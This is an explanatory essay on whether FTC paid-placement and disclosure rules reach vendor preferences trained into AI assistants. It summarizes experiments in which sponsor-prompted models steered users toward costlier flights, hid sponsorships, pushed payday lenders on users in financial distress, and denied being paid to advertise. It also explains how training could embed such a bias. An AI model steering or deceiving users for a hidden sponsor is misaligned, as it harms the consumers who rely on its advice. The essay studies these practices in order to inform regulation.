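# Do paid-placement disclosure laws cover an AI assistant trained to favor a vendor?

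## What is a paid preference in model weights, and how does it differ from an advertisement?

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what to buy. Search engines have long sold vendors labeled advertisements next to the results for such questions. With an assistant, a vendor could instead pay the developer (the company that trains the underlying model) to adjust the model so that its answers tend to name the vendor's product. The shopper would then see a recommendation but no advertisement.

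A paid preference is a tendency to favor a vendor, trained into a model in return for money or another benefit. The United States and the European Union have rules on sponsored search results, endorsements and advisers with conflicts of interest, but most of them are older than AI assistants. Whether they fit paid preferences depends a good deal on how a model comes to name a product, such as when a shopkeeper asks it which accounting software to buy.

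### How a model comes to name a product

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside it (often billions) that determine how it answers. When the assistant writes "For a small shop I would choose" and then names an accounting program, it computes the brand name the same way it computes the word "shop", because the weights contain no separate table of product ratings.

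Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Fine-tuning is further training to change the model's behavior. It usually starts by training the model to imitate example answers. Next, in preference training, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which each answer receives a numerical reward.

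In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to give a recommendation and a final pick. In 26 categories, the brand the models picked most often differed from the one they named most often. In project management software, probably the closest category to the shopkeeper's question, the models most often named Trello but picked Asana.

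Parikh tested three open model families, whose maker releases a copy after each training stage, to find where the change begins. Part of the habit of recommending a brand other than the most famous one was already present after pretraining. One early-stage model, from the Tulu family, completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. Training on example answers mostly didn't change the picks. Preference training then raised the recommended brand's share against the famous one by 11 to 24 percentage points.

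Yet the preference data hardly mentioned brands. One family's data held 260,000 pairs of answers, and when Parikh searched them for relevant recommendation requests, the eventual favorite appeared in the winning answer only three times. Parikh suspects that the judging models' preferences carry over to the trained model. Some evidence supports this. GPT-4o had rated Tulu's training answers, and preference training moved Tulu's picks toward GPT-4o's favorite brands by 8 points (90% interval, 2 to 14). The result is modest and comes from one family, and Parikh had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. If it holds up, a model can come to favor a vendor through training material that never mentions the vendor.

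### Where money can enter

In the familiar kind of advertisement, a vendor buys a labeled card that appears beside the assistant's answer. A separate system chooses and prices the card, and the answer is the same with or without it.

Many assistants also search for documents related to the question before they reply and add them to the text that the model works from, a step called retrieval. A vendor who can pay to move a document up the search ranking can change what the model bases its answer on. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, point out that the reply still reads as unsponsored. Vendors can also try to influence the answer without paying the assistant's maker, by rewriting web pages. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which manipulated pages made Bing about 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target camera.

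An operator can also create a preference through the system prompt, the written instructions it gives the model before the user's first message. A line such as "where it fits, suggest X's software" might be enough. The shopkeeper never sees that line, but it is written in a file, and the operator can delete it in a minute.

A vendor can also pay to influence the model's training. It might pay for fine-tuning examples in which a helpful bookkeeper recommends X. Or the developer might change the reward, either by adding a small bonus whenever an answer names X or by telling the judges to prefer such answers. Either way, the effect is stored in the weights and remains after the developer deletes the examples or removes the bonus. Here, "paid preference" means only a preference created through training in these ways.

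It is less clear how much a preference in the weights matters when the assistant has other information. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested three commercial models and found that well-known brands took every recommendation when the products looked identical. The advantage vanished as soon as the product descriptions differed in any sign of quality, but assistants don't always have such descriptions. In a spot check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 could have searched the web for all 42 categories but did so for none of them. Chu and Hou also measured preferences left by ordinary training, and a developer working under a contract could train in a stronger one.

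### What the training does, in numbers

A toy example shows the mechanism. Say the model has just written "For a small shop I would choose", and only three vendors are in play. It gives X a probability of 20%, Y 50% and Z 30%. Underneath, the model computes a score *s* for each name and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(X) = e^s(X) / (e^s(X) + e^s(Y) + e^s(Z))

Now the developer trains on an answer that recommends X. The algorithm measures how improbable the model found that answer, as −ln p(X), and moves the scores in the direction that shrinks this number. By the calculus, X's score rises by the step size times (1 − p(X)), and each rival's score falls by the step size times the rival's own probability. With a step size of 0.5, X gains 0.40, Y loses 0.25 and Z loses 0.15. Feeding the new scores back into the formula gives X 32%. Repeating the step gives the following:

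| Training examples praising X | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 41% | 27% |
| 3 | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| 5 | 69% | 17% | 14% |

The probabilities of Y and Z fell because probabilities have to add up to 100%, even though none of the five examples criticized either product. Real training takes far smaller steps over far more examples, and it adjusts the weights that produce the scores. The model also uses those weights to answer other questions, so the shift can appear in conversations about invoicing or sales tax that no example covered.

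A reward bonus produces a similar result without any example text. Developers commonly pair the reward with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the standard version, the model scores highest by multiplying the odds of each rewarded answer by e^(bonus ÷ penalty strength). If the bonus equals the penalty strength, X's odds grow by a factor of about 2.7, which raises its probability from 20% to about 40%.

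A paid preference in model weights is hard to label. Out of 100 shopkeepers who ask the question, 20 would have got X from the untrained model and 69 get it from the trained one. So roughly 49 of the 69 recommendations exist because of the training, and they may match the other 20 word for word. If the developer marked every mention of X as sponsored, the label would be wrong about 20 times in 69. It would also miss the answers in which the training only dropped Z from a list of options. With an ordinary advertisement, a reader can delete the sponsored card and read what remains. To read the shopkeeper's answer without the paid preference, somebody would have to run a copy of the model that never had the training.

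### Qiu and Mei's taxonomy

Qiu and Mei build their account of AI advertising on this same comparison. They define commercial influence as a change in the probability that the system recommends or selects a product, measured against what would have happened with no intervention:

effect = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u the user's preferences, c the context and π the intervention. "Do" means that somebody imposed the condition, as in an experiment. In the toy example, the effect is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. The definition applies whether π is a line in a system prompt or a month of fine-tuning.

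They then sort influence into four tiers by what the intervention changes. Product advertising (tier 1) changes which product the answer mentions, so the shopkeeper reads "X". Content framing (tier 2) changes the category or story the answer emphasizes. For example, the answer might stress the dangers of keeping books in a spreadsheet, which helps every seller of accounting software and the largest one most. Behavioral redirection (tier 3) influences the next step, perhaps by proposing that the shopkeeper start a free trial tonight. An agent acting for the user may connect to one vendor's service without mentioning its rivals. Preference shaping (tier 4) works over months of conversations, until the shopkeeper judges all accounting software by the features that X happens to have.

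Detection gets harder at higher tiers. Qiu and Mei write that tier 2 has "no localized span to label". A paid preference in the weights has the same problem even at tier 1, where the product's name is visible, because the name alone does not show whether it appears as a result of the payment. Qiu and Mei draw their case studies from retrieval and agents, and give training less attention than it probably deserves.

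They also separate influence by its source. A company may pay the platform, the platform may favor its own products, or outsiders may manipulate the system without the platform's help. They think the remedies are disclosure, antitrust enforcement and platform security, respectively. The distinction is useful for lawyers because all three sources can produce the same sentence on the shopkeeper's screen.

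### Five cases behind one answer

Imagine that the assistant tells the shopkeeper to buy X, in identical words each time. What happened beforehand could be any of these:

- Case A: the vendor of X paid the developer to favor X, and the developer trained the model to do so.
- Case B: the vendor funded or supplied training data, perhaps thousands of good bookkeeping answers with X in the worked examples, and the developer promised nothing about rank.
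- Case C: the developer sells X itself and trained the model to favor its own product.
- Case D: nobody paid. The model leans toward X because of the ordinary web text and general training that went into it.
- Case E: a deployer, the company that offers the assistant to users, licensed a model that already leaned toward X and did not know it. A bank with a chat helper for small businesses would be an example.

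Case D is normal for these systems. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) reports that, across 50 questions per industry, assistants named Deloitte in about 75% of the answers on consulting and Amazon in 54% of those on e-commerce. Size does not fully explain the pattern. McKinsey was sixth by size among the consultancies in the sample, but it ranked first among the leading firms when early mentions were given more weight. So there is no neutral model to compare with case A. The "no intervention" baseline in Qiu and Mei's formula already favors some firms, and they concede that commercial framing and a model's organic bias are hard to tell apart.

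For case B, the effect of a vendor's data may depend more on its content than on its amount. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) describes a model, fine-tuned on 700,000 examples to grade how well ads match searches, that rated one retailer's ads above most others'. Retraining the model without a random half of that retailer's examples barely changed the retailer's rank. Removing half of only the favorably graded examples lowered its rank, although its own score barely moved (from 59.6% to 59.7%). The effect is small, and an ad grader is quite different from a chat assistant, but a vendor that supplies only flattering material is supplying the kind of data that affected the ranking in this study.

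Parikh measured a counterpart to Case C, but the results don't prove intent. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Anthropic's own Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. A model may favor its own name simply because it was trained to identify itself by that name. By contrast, Google's models recommended Google search and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did.

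### What assistants carry in late 2026

Nobody has publicly documented a paid preference trained into the weights of a commercial assistant. The advertising that does exist sits beside the answer.

OpenAI runs the largest documented advertising program inside a chat assistant. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By October 21, the program covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The shopkeeper is part of the audience for these ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) mentions people "choosing software for their business" among those who bring decisions to ChatGPT. The ads appear below the reply. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one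 set of models and code finds candidate ads, an auction sets their placement and price, and a separate system writes the reply.

OpenAI calls its central promise "answer independence". Its page *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The page adds that OpenAI optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads are always labeled and visually separate. Chief executive Sam Altman went a little further in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*, writing, "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

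Case A would clearly break Altman's pledge. Case B is arguable, because a vendor who pays for training data can say that the money bought better bookkeeping answers and no particular recommendation. Case C involves no outside money, so only the broader language about helpfulness could apply. OpenAI has also begun to test Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced in September. These let a user chat with an agent that a business sponsors, but the user gets there by clicking an ad.

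Google places search and shopping ads above and below its AI Overviews, the generated summaries on top of search results, and in some markets inside them. Its conversational search, AI Mode, also carries labeled ads. In October, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported that these were expanding to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Two weeks later, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described one answer with four sponsored placements. The Gemini app may be next, judging by a Google DeepMind job listing reported on December 5 in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026).

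Qiu and Mei collected the official positions of the companies behind the other large assistants as of May 2026. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answer, with an introductory line explaining how they relate to the conversation. Meta may use conversations with its assistant to personalize ads across its apps, and has disclosed no paid placement in the chat itself. Perplexity shows product cards and states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among them. Anthropic has promised that Claude will have no ads, no advertiser influence on its responses and no unsolicited "third-party product placements". The last promise does not cover Anthropic's own products, so it does not rule out case C.

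As of that survey, Qiu and Mei knew of no working product that had disclosed an auction for placing sponsored content inside the generated text. Researchers have designed such auctions, including one in which advertisers bid over individual tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model trained or fine-tuned to earn advertising revenue. The lack of a documented case does little to answer that, because cases A and D look identical to the shopkeeper.

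## How far do assistants favor a sponsor, and do users notice?

Nobody has documented a paid preference in a commercial assistant, so the best evidence comes from experiments that imitate one. The main experiments put the sponsor in the system prompt instead of training the preference into the model's weights. They measure how readily a model favors the sponsor, how many people follow its advice, and how many notice the favoritism. The results on people probably apply to a trained-in preference better than the results on models do.

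### A sponsor in the system prompt

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named a few sponsoring airlines and suggested, without insisting, that the model favor their flights. The researchers drew the sponsors at random in each trial so that any bias toward a particular airline would average out. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

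Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Two rewordings of the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference, so the spread seems to come from the models rather than the phrasing. Newer versions have replaced most of these models, so the ranking may well have changed.

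The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often when details in the request, such as the user's job, suggested that the user was well-off. The average rate was 64% for these users and 49% for users who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 points for Claude Opus 4.5. I trust the averages more than the gaps for single models because the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

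In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open models, with 100 trials per model. The two OpenAI models recommended the sponsored flight 53% of the time and the open models 47%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team also varied the user's wealth and the site's commission separately. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the sponsored share from between 10% and 15% to around 90%, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by a few percentage points at most. So two shopkeepers could ask the same question and get different answers because one mentioned a second shop, which suggests wealth. An investigator who tested only one kind of customer could miss the steering.

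In another test by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored flight in at least some trials. GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the setting, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but some answers left out important information. When they raised the sponsored flight, the newest commercial models nearly always gave the price, while Qwen 3 Next left it out 24% of the time and GPT-3.5 left it out 92% of the time. Models failed to mention the sponsorship far more often, in 65% of these cases on average. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models least inclined to recommend the sponsored flight in the first test, left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

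These percentages are rough because another model did the grading. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to different graders, GPT-4o judged that 33% hid a sponsorship and an open model judged that 5% did. Graders disagreed even on the simpler question of which flight the assistant had recommended, with estimates of how often it chose the sponsored one ranging from 47% to 71%.

In the last test, the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures come from a keyword count, so they include some replies that named a lender only to warn against it, but a hand check suggested that such replies were rare.

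### How many shoppers follow the advice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 eBook readers in the United States to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the others, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

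One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Participants in the other four groups each chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one chat group, the model described all the books neutrally but listed the sponsored ones first. In the other three, the system prompt told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups also saw a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In another, the prompt also told the model to hide what it was doing.

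| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought the system had promoted. The last column gives the average share they got right, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero.

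Putting the sponsored books first in a chat had little effect on what users chose. Instructing the models to persuade raised the sponsored books' share of choices by 34 percentage points over that, and the five models did not differ significantly. The models praised the sponsored books, in descriptions that ran 67 words longer on average, and gave the other books caveats or a flat line or two. Criticizing the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did, but this is only a correlation, because the models decided when to use each technique. They rarely made up facts outright. For the shopkeeper, that would mean an answer in which everything said about X is true and Y and Z are described a little less warmly.

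Participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between groups, so people the models had steered did not seem to value their books less.

### Who notices, and what a label changes

When the model openly tried to persuade people, 22% of them reported bias. When the prompt also told the model to hide its purpose, 15% did so. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the model had promoted.

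The label and warning lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a 12-point drop to a 1-point rise. Even a 12-point drop would leave the labeled chatbot far more persuasive than the search page. The labeled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabeled group, as part of a second study.

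In a smaller experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested advertisements inside a chatbot's everyday answers. They recruited 179 people in the United States to try the chatbot, supposedly to assess its personality. Participants wrote a story, planned meals or drafted a cover letter, then used the chatbot freely. Some had plain GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Others had a version prompted to work a product into the answer wherever one was relevant. For some participants in this second group, a small "Sponsored" link appeared at the bottom right of each answer containing an ad.

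Between 67% and 88% of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant said of the chatbot, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." People rated GPT-4o with unlabeled ads as more helpful and credible than GPT-4o without ads. When the ads were labeled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy. Each group had only about 30 members, so the differences between groups are suggestive at best.

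*Ads That Talk Back*, a set of slides by Tang, Sun and colleagues, reports that about half of the participants who had the label noticed it and 2 clicked on it. The earlier paper reports 3 or 4 clicks. Many more people asked the bot in the chat to leave out a brand or explain why it had mentioned one. This did not always help, and one participant complained, "I asked if it was being paid to advertise and it said no."

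### From the prompt to the weights

In all of these experiments, the preference was in the prompt. The team that ran the 179-person study also fine-tuned an open model, Phi-4-Ads, to serve ads, but the participants never talked to it. A model trained to serve ads also differs from one that favors a single vendor whenever accounting software comes up.

The findings about people should carry over fairly well to trained models, because a shopper sees only the finished text. If a trained model and a prompted model write the same paragraph about X, the shopper can't react to them differently. But the texts might differ, since a prompted model that is trying to sell can sound like it, while a trained one may just name X. My guess is that the closest match in the book experiment is the group whose model hid its persuasion. That model was less persuasive, but also harder to detect.

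The findings about models carry over much less. Wu and colleagues measured how a model responds when an operator's suggestion conflicts with the user's interest, so Claude Opus 4.5's 28% measures its resistance to that suggestion. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand answers that praise X would have no suggestion to resist, and the strength of its preference would depend mainly on how hard the developer had trained it.

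Disclosure would probably get worse if the preference were trained into the model rather than written in its prompt. A model can tell the user about a sponsor named in its prompt, even if it usually doesn't. With a trained preference, the prompt wouldn't mention the sponsor, so the developer would have to add that information or train the model to disclose the deal. Otherwise, if the shopkeeper asked whether anybody had paid for the recommendation, the model might well answer no, and nothing in its prompt would contradict that answer.

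Parikh provides evidence about the weights themselves, from models with no known sponsor. Preference training shifted more than their brand choices. Asked to choose a sauce, one small open model answered pesto 5% of the time after pretraining and 67% after preference training, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Ordinary training can evidently change a model's choices a lot by accident, so a developer could plausibly do the same on purpose. These results don't show how large a deliberate preference would be, or how well it would hold up when a user objected.

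### Would asking for a table help?

Maier and colleagues also tested a remedy by adding one of four short sentences to the user's message in the flight test and counting how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added to the user's message | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
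| Disregard instructions to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Compare all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The table request worked best, and it also worked better than an instruction from the operator. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its sponsored rate fell from 45% to 26%. The same instruction had backfired on GPT-5.1 in Wu and colleagues' original experiment, where sponsored rates were often above 90%. The bank in case E therefore may not be able to cancel an inherited preference by adding a line to its own prompt.

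Besides the table, the winning sentence includes an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which in this test was always the one without a sponsor. That instruction alone produced most of the drop in sponsored recommendations. With the request for an independent advisor, which a real customer might make, the open models still recommended the sponsor about a fifth of the time. One of them, Gemma 4 E4B, recommended it as often as before.

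The sentence about disregarding instructions should do very little against a preference in the weights, since there is no instruction to disregard. The price rule is more likely to work. On the ten open models, the table sentence divided the odds of a sponsored recommendation by about 87. If it did the same to the toy model from the first section, X would fall from 69% to between 2% and 3%. So a clear enough criterion can outweigh a trained-in preference.

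The flight test may not show how an assistant would answer the shopkeeper, because it gave the model every fact it needed, including both flights' prices and schedules. The shopkeeper asks an open question, so the assistant has to fill in the comparison table itself. The preference could then affect which programs and features it includes and which drawbacks it mentions. Price alone is also a poor basis for choosing accounting software, and "best for a small shop" is vague enough that the preference could easily affect the recommendation.

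Parikh's results support the same conclusion. The brand that a model gave when simply asked to name one appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists but was its final pick only 31% of the time. Listing the options did not make the choice neutral. The final picks differed from the most-named brand in ten more categories than when the models had to recommend a single brand straight away. These models had no criterion to apply and no prices to compare, so the result doesn't refute the remedy, but it does suggest that the list alone contributes little.

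The remedy should therefore work best when a shopkeeper supplies the facts, such as by pasting in the price pages of three programs and asking for the cheapest one that handles sales tax. In support of this, Chu and Hou found that well-known brands lost their advantage once product descriptions differed in quality. The remedy probably works worst when the shopkeeper asks the assistant to compare the leading programs from memory, which I suspect is the more common request. A developer that wanted to protect a paid preference could also train the assistant on requests for comparison tables. None of these experiments tested the remedy on a model trained to favor a sponsor.

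### Misled, and about something that matters?

A deception claim under US law requires, among other things, a practice likely to mislead consumers about something likely to affect their choice.

The experiments give good support for the claim that users are misled. Most people did not notice when a model was working for a sponsor, and about half of those shown a label overlooked it. But failing to notice an influence isn't quite the same as holding a false belief, and a defendant could argue that users know AI companies need revenue. One participant thought the ads were mere suggestions, which is better evidence of a false belief. The chatbot told another participant that nobody was paying it, which is stronger evidence still. People may also grow warier as ads in assistants become familiar, so results from early 2026 may overstate how easily later users are misled.

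A 34-point difference between randomly assigned groups shows that the steering changes what people buy, at least for eBooks. But the model in case D, which nobody paid, could steer people just as strongly. The evidence is weaker on whether people would choose differently if they knew about the payment. A vendor's lawyer would argue that if telling people about the sponsorship made no significant difference, leaving out the label can hardly have mattered. The reply is that many participants never connected the label with the advice. Even with the label and a warning, the average identification score was only 35%.

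The best evidence on that second question comes from the end of the book experiment. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. On the search page it fell by 1 point, which could be chance. The book was worth about $7, whereas the shopkeeper may be stuck with the accounting software for years.

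## Do the FTC's rules on sponsored search results reach an answer with no separate ad?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would be the U.S. agency most likely to bring a case about the shopkeeper's answer. It enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban mentions neither search engines nor advertisements, and it applies to door-to-door salesmen as well as websites. But most of what the FTC and its staff have written about hidden payment concerns pages with an identifiable ad, and the shopkeeper's answer doesn't contain one.

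### The deception test

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter summarizing its past cases for a congressional committee. First, a company's representation, omission or other practice must be likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what people do about a product. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was actually deceived.

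A representation can be implied. "For a small shop I would choose X" literally states only a choice, but a shopkeeper may well take it to mean that the assistant picked X because X suits small shops. Sometimes the FTC can identify such an implied claim from the words and the setting, and sometimes it needs outside evidence of how people understand the statement.

A company can also mislead by omission, when it withholds information that people need to avoid a false belief. The FTC adds that an omission isn't deceptive merely because consumers would have benefited from the information. So failing to tell the shopkeeper about the payment is deceptive only if it leaves the shopkeeper with a false belief, such as the belief that nobody paid.

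The developer might reply that the answer is only an opinion. The FTC generally leaves opinions alone if people understand where they come from, but it can act against one that misrepresents its basis. The FTC would only have to show that the answer appeared to be based on the software's merits when it was based partly on money, so no one would have to decide whether a language model can hold an honest opinion.

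A customer's interpretation must be reasonable, so a baker is not liable to the few customers who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. For a bank's small-business helper, the test would be how an ordinary small-business owner would react.

The FTC presumes materiality for express claims, implied claims that the seller intended, and information about a product's purpose, performance or cost. Otherwise, it may need a survey or testimony to prove materiality. It also hesitates to bring cases about cheap, frequently bought products that buyers can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat business. An eBook comes close to that description, but accounting software does not, because a shop may use it for years.

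### Paid placement and paid inclusion

In July 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert asked the FTC to investigate seven search companies, including AltaVista, Microsoft and AOL Time Warner, for putting undisclosed ads in their results. FTC staff replied in June 2002 with a letter whose terms are still used to discuss ads in search results.

In the letter, the FTC (2002) staff defined paid placement as any program in which a website can pay for a higher rank, so that relevance alone no longer decides the order. Paid inclusion lets a website pay to enter the pool from which the search engine draws its results, when the engine might otherwise have missed the site or added it later. A software seller that buys the top spot is using paid placement, while one that pays the engine to read its whole site every night is using paid inclusion and may still rank low in the results.

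The FTC staff wanted a clear label on every paid placement. They reasoned that search engines had historically ranked results by relevance, so people could reasonably expect impartial ranking, and an engine that departed from it might have to tell them. The staff were less concerned about paid inclusion, which can give people more choices. But they said that if a paid-inclusion program distorted the ranking, the engine should prominently disclose the program or its effect. If every listed site had paid, the engine should disclose that too. According to ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 2*, an FTC official later wanted engines to disclose paid inclusion even when it didn't raise a site's rank.

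The staff also asked search companies not to make statements that might mislead people about how a result was produced. This request is separate from labeling and fits an AI assistant unchanged.

The FTC staff cited a Consumers Union survey that gave mixed evidence that people cared. In it, 60% of US internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. When the surveyors explained the practice, 80% called disclosure important, but 56% said that clear notice would make no difference to them. The staff still concluded that the information was likely to be important to consumers.

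They recommended no action against the seven companies, and wrote that this decided nothing about whether the companies had broken the law.

### The 2013 letters and the statement on disguised ads

Eleven years later, Engle (2013), the FTC's associate director for advertising practices, sent updated guidance to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and 17 specialized ones, according to the FTC. Under the letter to the general search engines, as quoted in Manatt's *FTC to Search Engines*, including or ranking a result "in whole or in part based on payment is a form of advertising". Engle also mentioned the voice assistants then appearing on phones, and said the principle would hold "regardless of the precise form search may take in the future" (quoted in eWeek). A shopkeeper who asks an AI assistant to recommend accounting software is searching in any ordinary sense of the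 word.

Most of Engle's practical advice was about visual cues and labels close to the paid result. But according to a cover note to the specialized engines, they could set ads apart from natural results "or otherwise make clear" that a third party's payment had helped to produce the results. A company with no ad to set apart can still make that clear.

The earlier guidance came from FTC staff, but the commissioners adopted its central conclusion in the *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015), published in the Federal Register in April 2016. They agreed that people ordinarily expect a search engine to use impartial criteria, and that knowing when payment got a result included or ranked higher would probably influence them. A search engine that doesn't clearly disclose the payment therefore deceives its users.

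The statement also covers ads that pass for something else. Its examples date back to a 1960s newspaper column describing local restaurants, which the FTC wanted labeled "ADVERTISEMENT" because it looked like independent reporting. In a later case, a bookseller mailed out what seemed to be a review torn from a magazine, with a sticky note reading "Try this. It works! J." The FTC treats such formats as deceptive even when the ad's claims about the product are all true. This matters for the shopkeeper because researchers found that models steering people toward sponsored books or flights rarely made up facts.

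Under the same statement, the FTC may presume materiality, depending on the facts, when a company passes off promotion as an independent product review or an expert's impartial view. The FTC would then not have to decide what the book experiment proves about shoppers who learn of a payment.

One footnote supports the vendor's side. When a brand pays to appear in a television drama, the FTC thinks the payment is unlikely to matter to viewers if the program makes no objective claim about the product, because there is no claim for them to believe too readily. A vendor could argue that a trained-in mention of X is similar to product placement. That argument might work if the model merely used X's name in a sample invoice, but it is weak for a recommendation, because the shopkeeper asked which program suits a small shop and the answer named one.

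### A comparison site that sold its rankings

The closest precedent is a settled case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), the company called its ratings and rankings "objective" and "unbiased" while selling lenders higher positions and adding or removing companies based on payment. Mondaq reports that emails between employees and advertisers showed that a lender's rank depended on how much it paid per click. deBanked's *Lender Ranking Website Accused By FTC Of Misleading Rankings* quotes LendEDU's assurance to readers that compensation did not influence its ratings "in anyway".

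The FTC also alleged that 90% of 126 Trustpilot reviews of LendEDU itself came from employees, their families and friends, or other associates.

The FTC's main charge was that LendEDU misrepresented how it arrived at its rankings, so the FTC did not have to identify one row of the table as the ad. Readers could not have separated the paid part from the rest, because one lender's payment could push another lender down. The trained model is similar, because Y and Z lose probability whenever X gains it.

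The final order dates from May 26, 2020, according to Deceptive Patterns' *In the Matter of LendEDU*. The FTC announced that it bars LendEDU and its operators from misrepresenting whether any ranking is objective or how compensation influences any content. They also had to disclose that influence and pay $350,000. The order runs for 20 years.

The LendEDU case has limits as a precedent. LendEDU settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory, and the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law before it issues a complaint. LendEDU had also explicitly promised objectivity and set a price for each position. A developer that trains a model to favor a vendor under an undisclosed contract may have done neither.

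The case also shows how paid rankings can reach people through a company that nobody paid. According to a second Mondaq article, LendEDU's list of refinancing companies appeared in Google as a "featured snippet", an unpaid excerpt shown with the search results. An assistant that trains on web pages or searches them could also pick up such a list. Its maker would have received nothing, which is case D, although payments to the list's publisher had influenced the recommendation.

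### "The Luring Test"

In May 2023, Atleson, an attorney in the FTC's advertising division, wrote about generative AI on the agency's business blog. The post, *The Luring Test*, warned that people may trust a chatbot too much because it seems neutral or seems to be on their side. It said that any generative AI output should separate what is organic from what is paid. It also said that people should know if a response steers them toward a product "because of a commercial relationship".

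The first sentence has the same problem as the search letters, because the trained model's answer has no organic part to separate. The second describes case A almost exactly. It concerns the reason for the steering, so it applies whether the developer put the sponsor in a prompt, an auction or the weights. According to Culp, Harned and Rovai's *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots*, a later FTC post told companies not to insert ads into a chat without making clear that they are paid content. That advice also presupposes a separate ad to insert.

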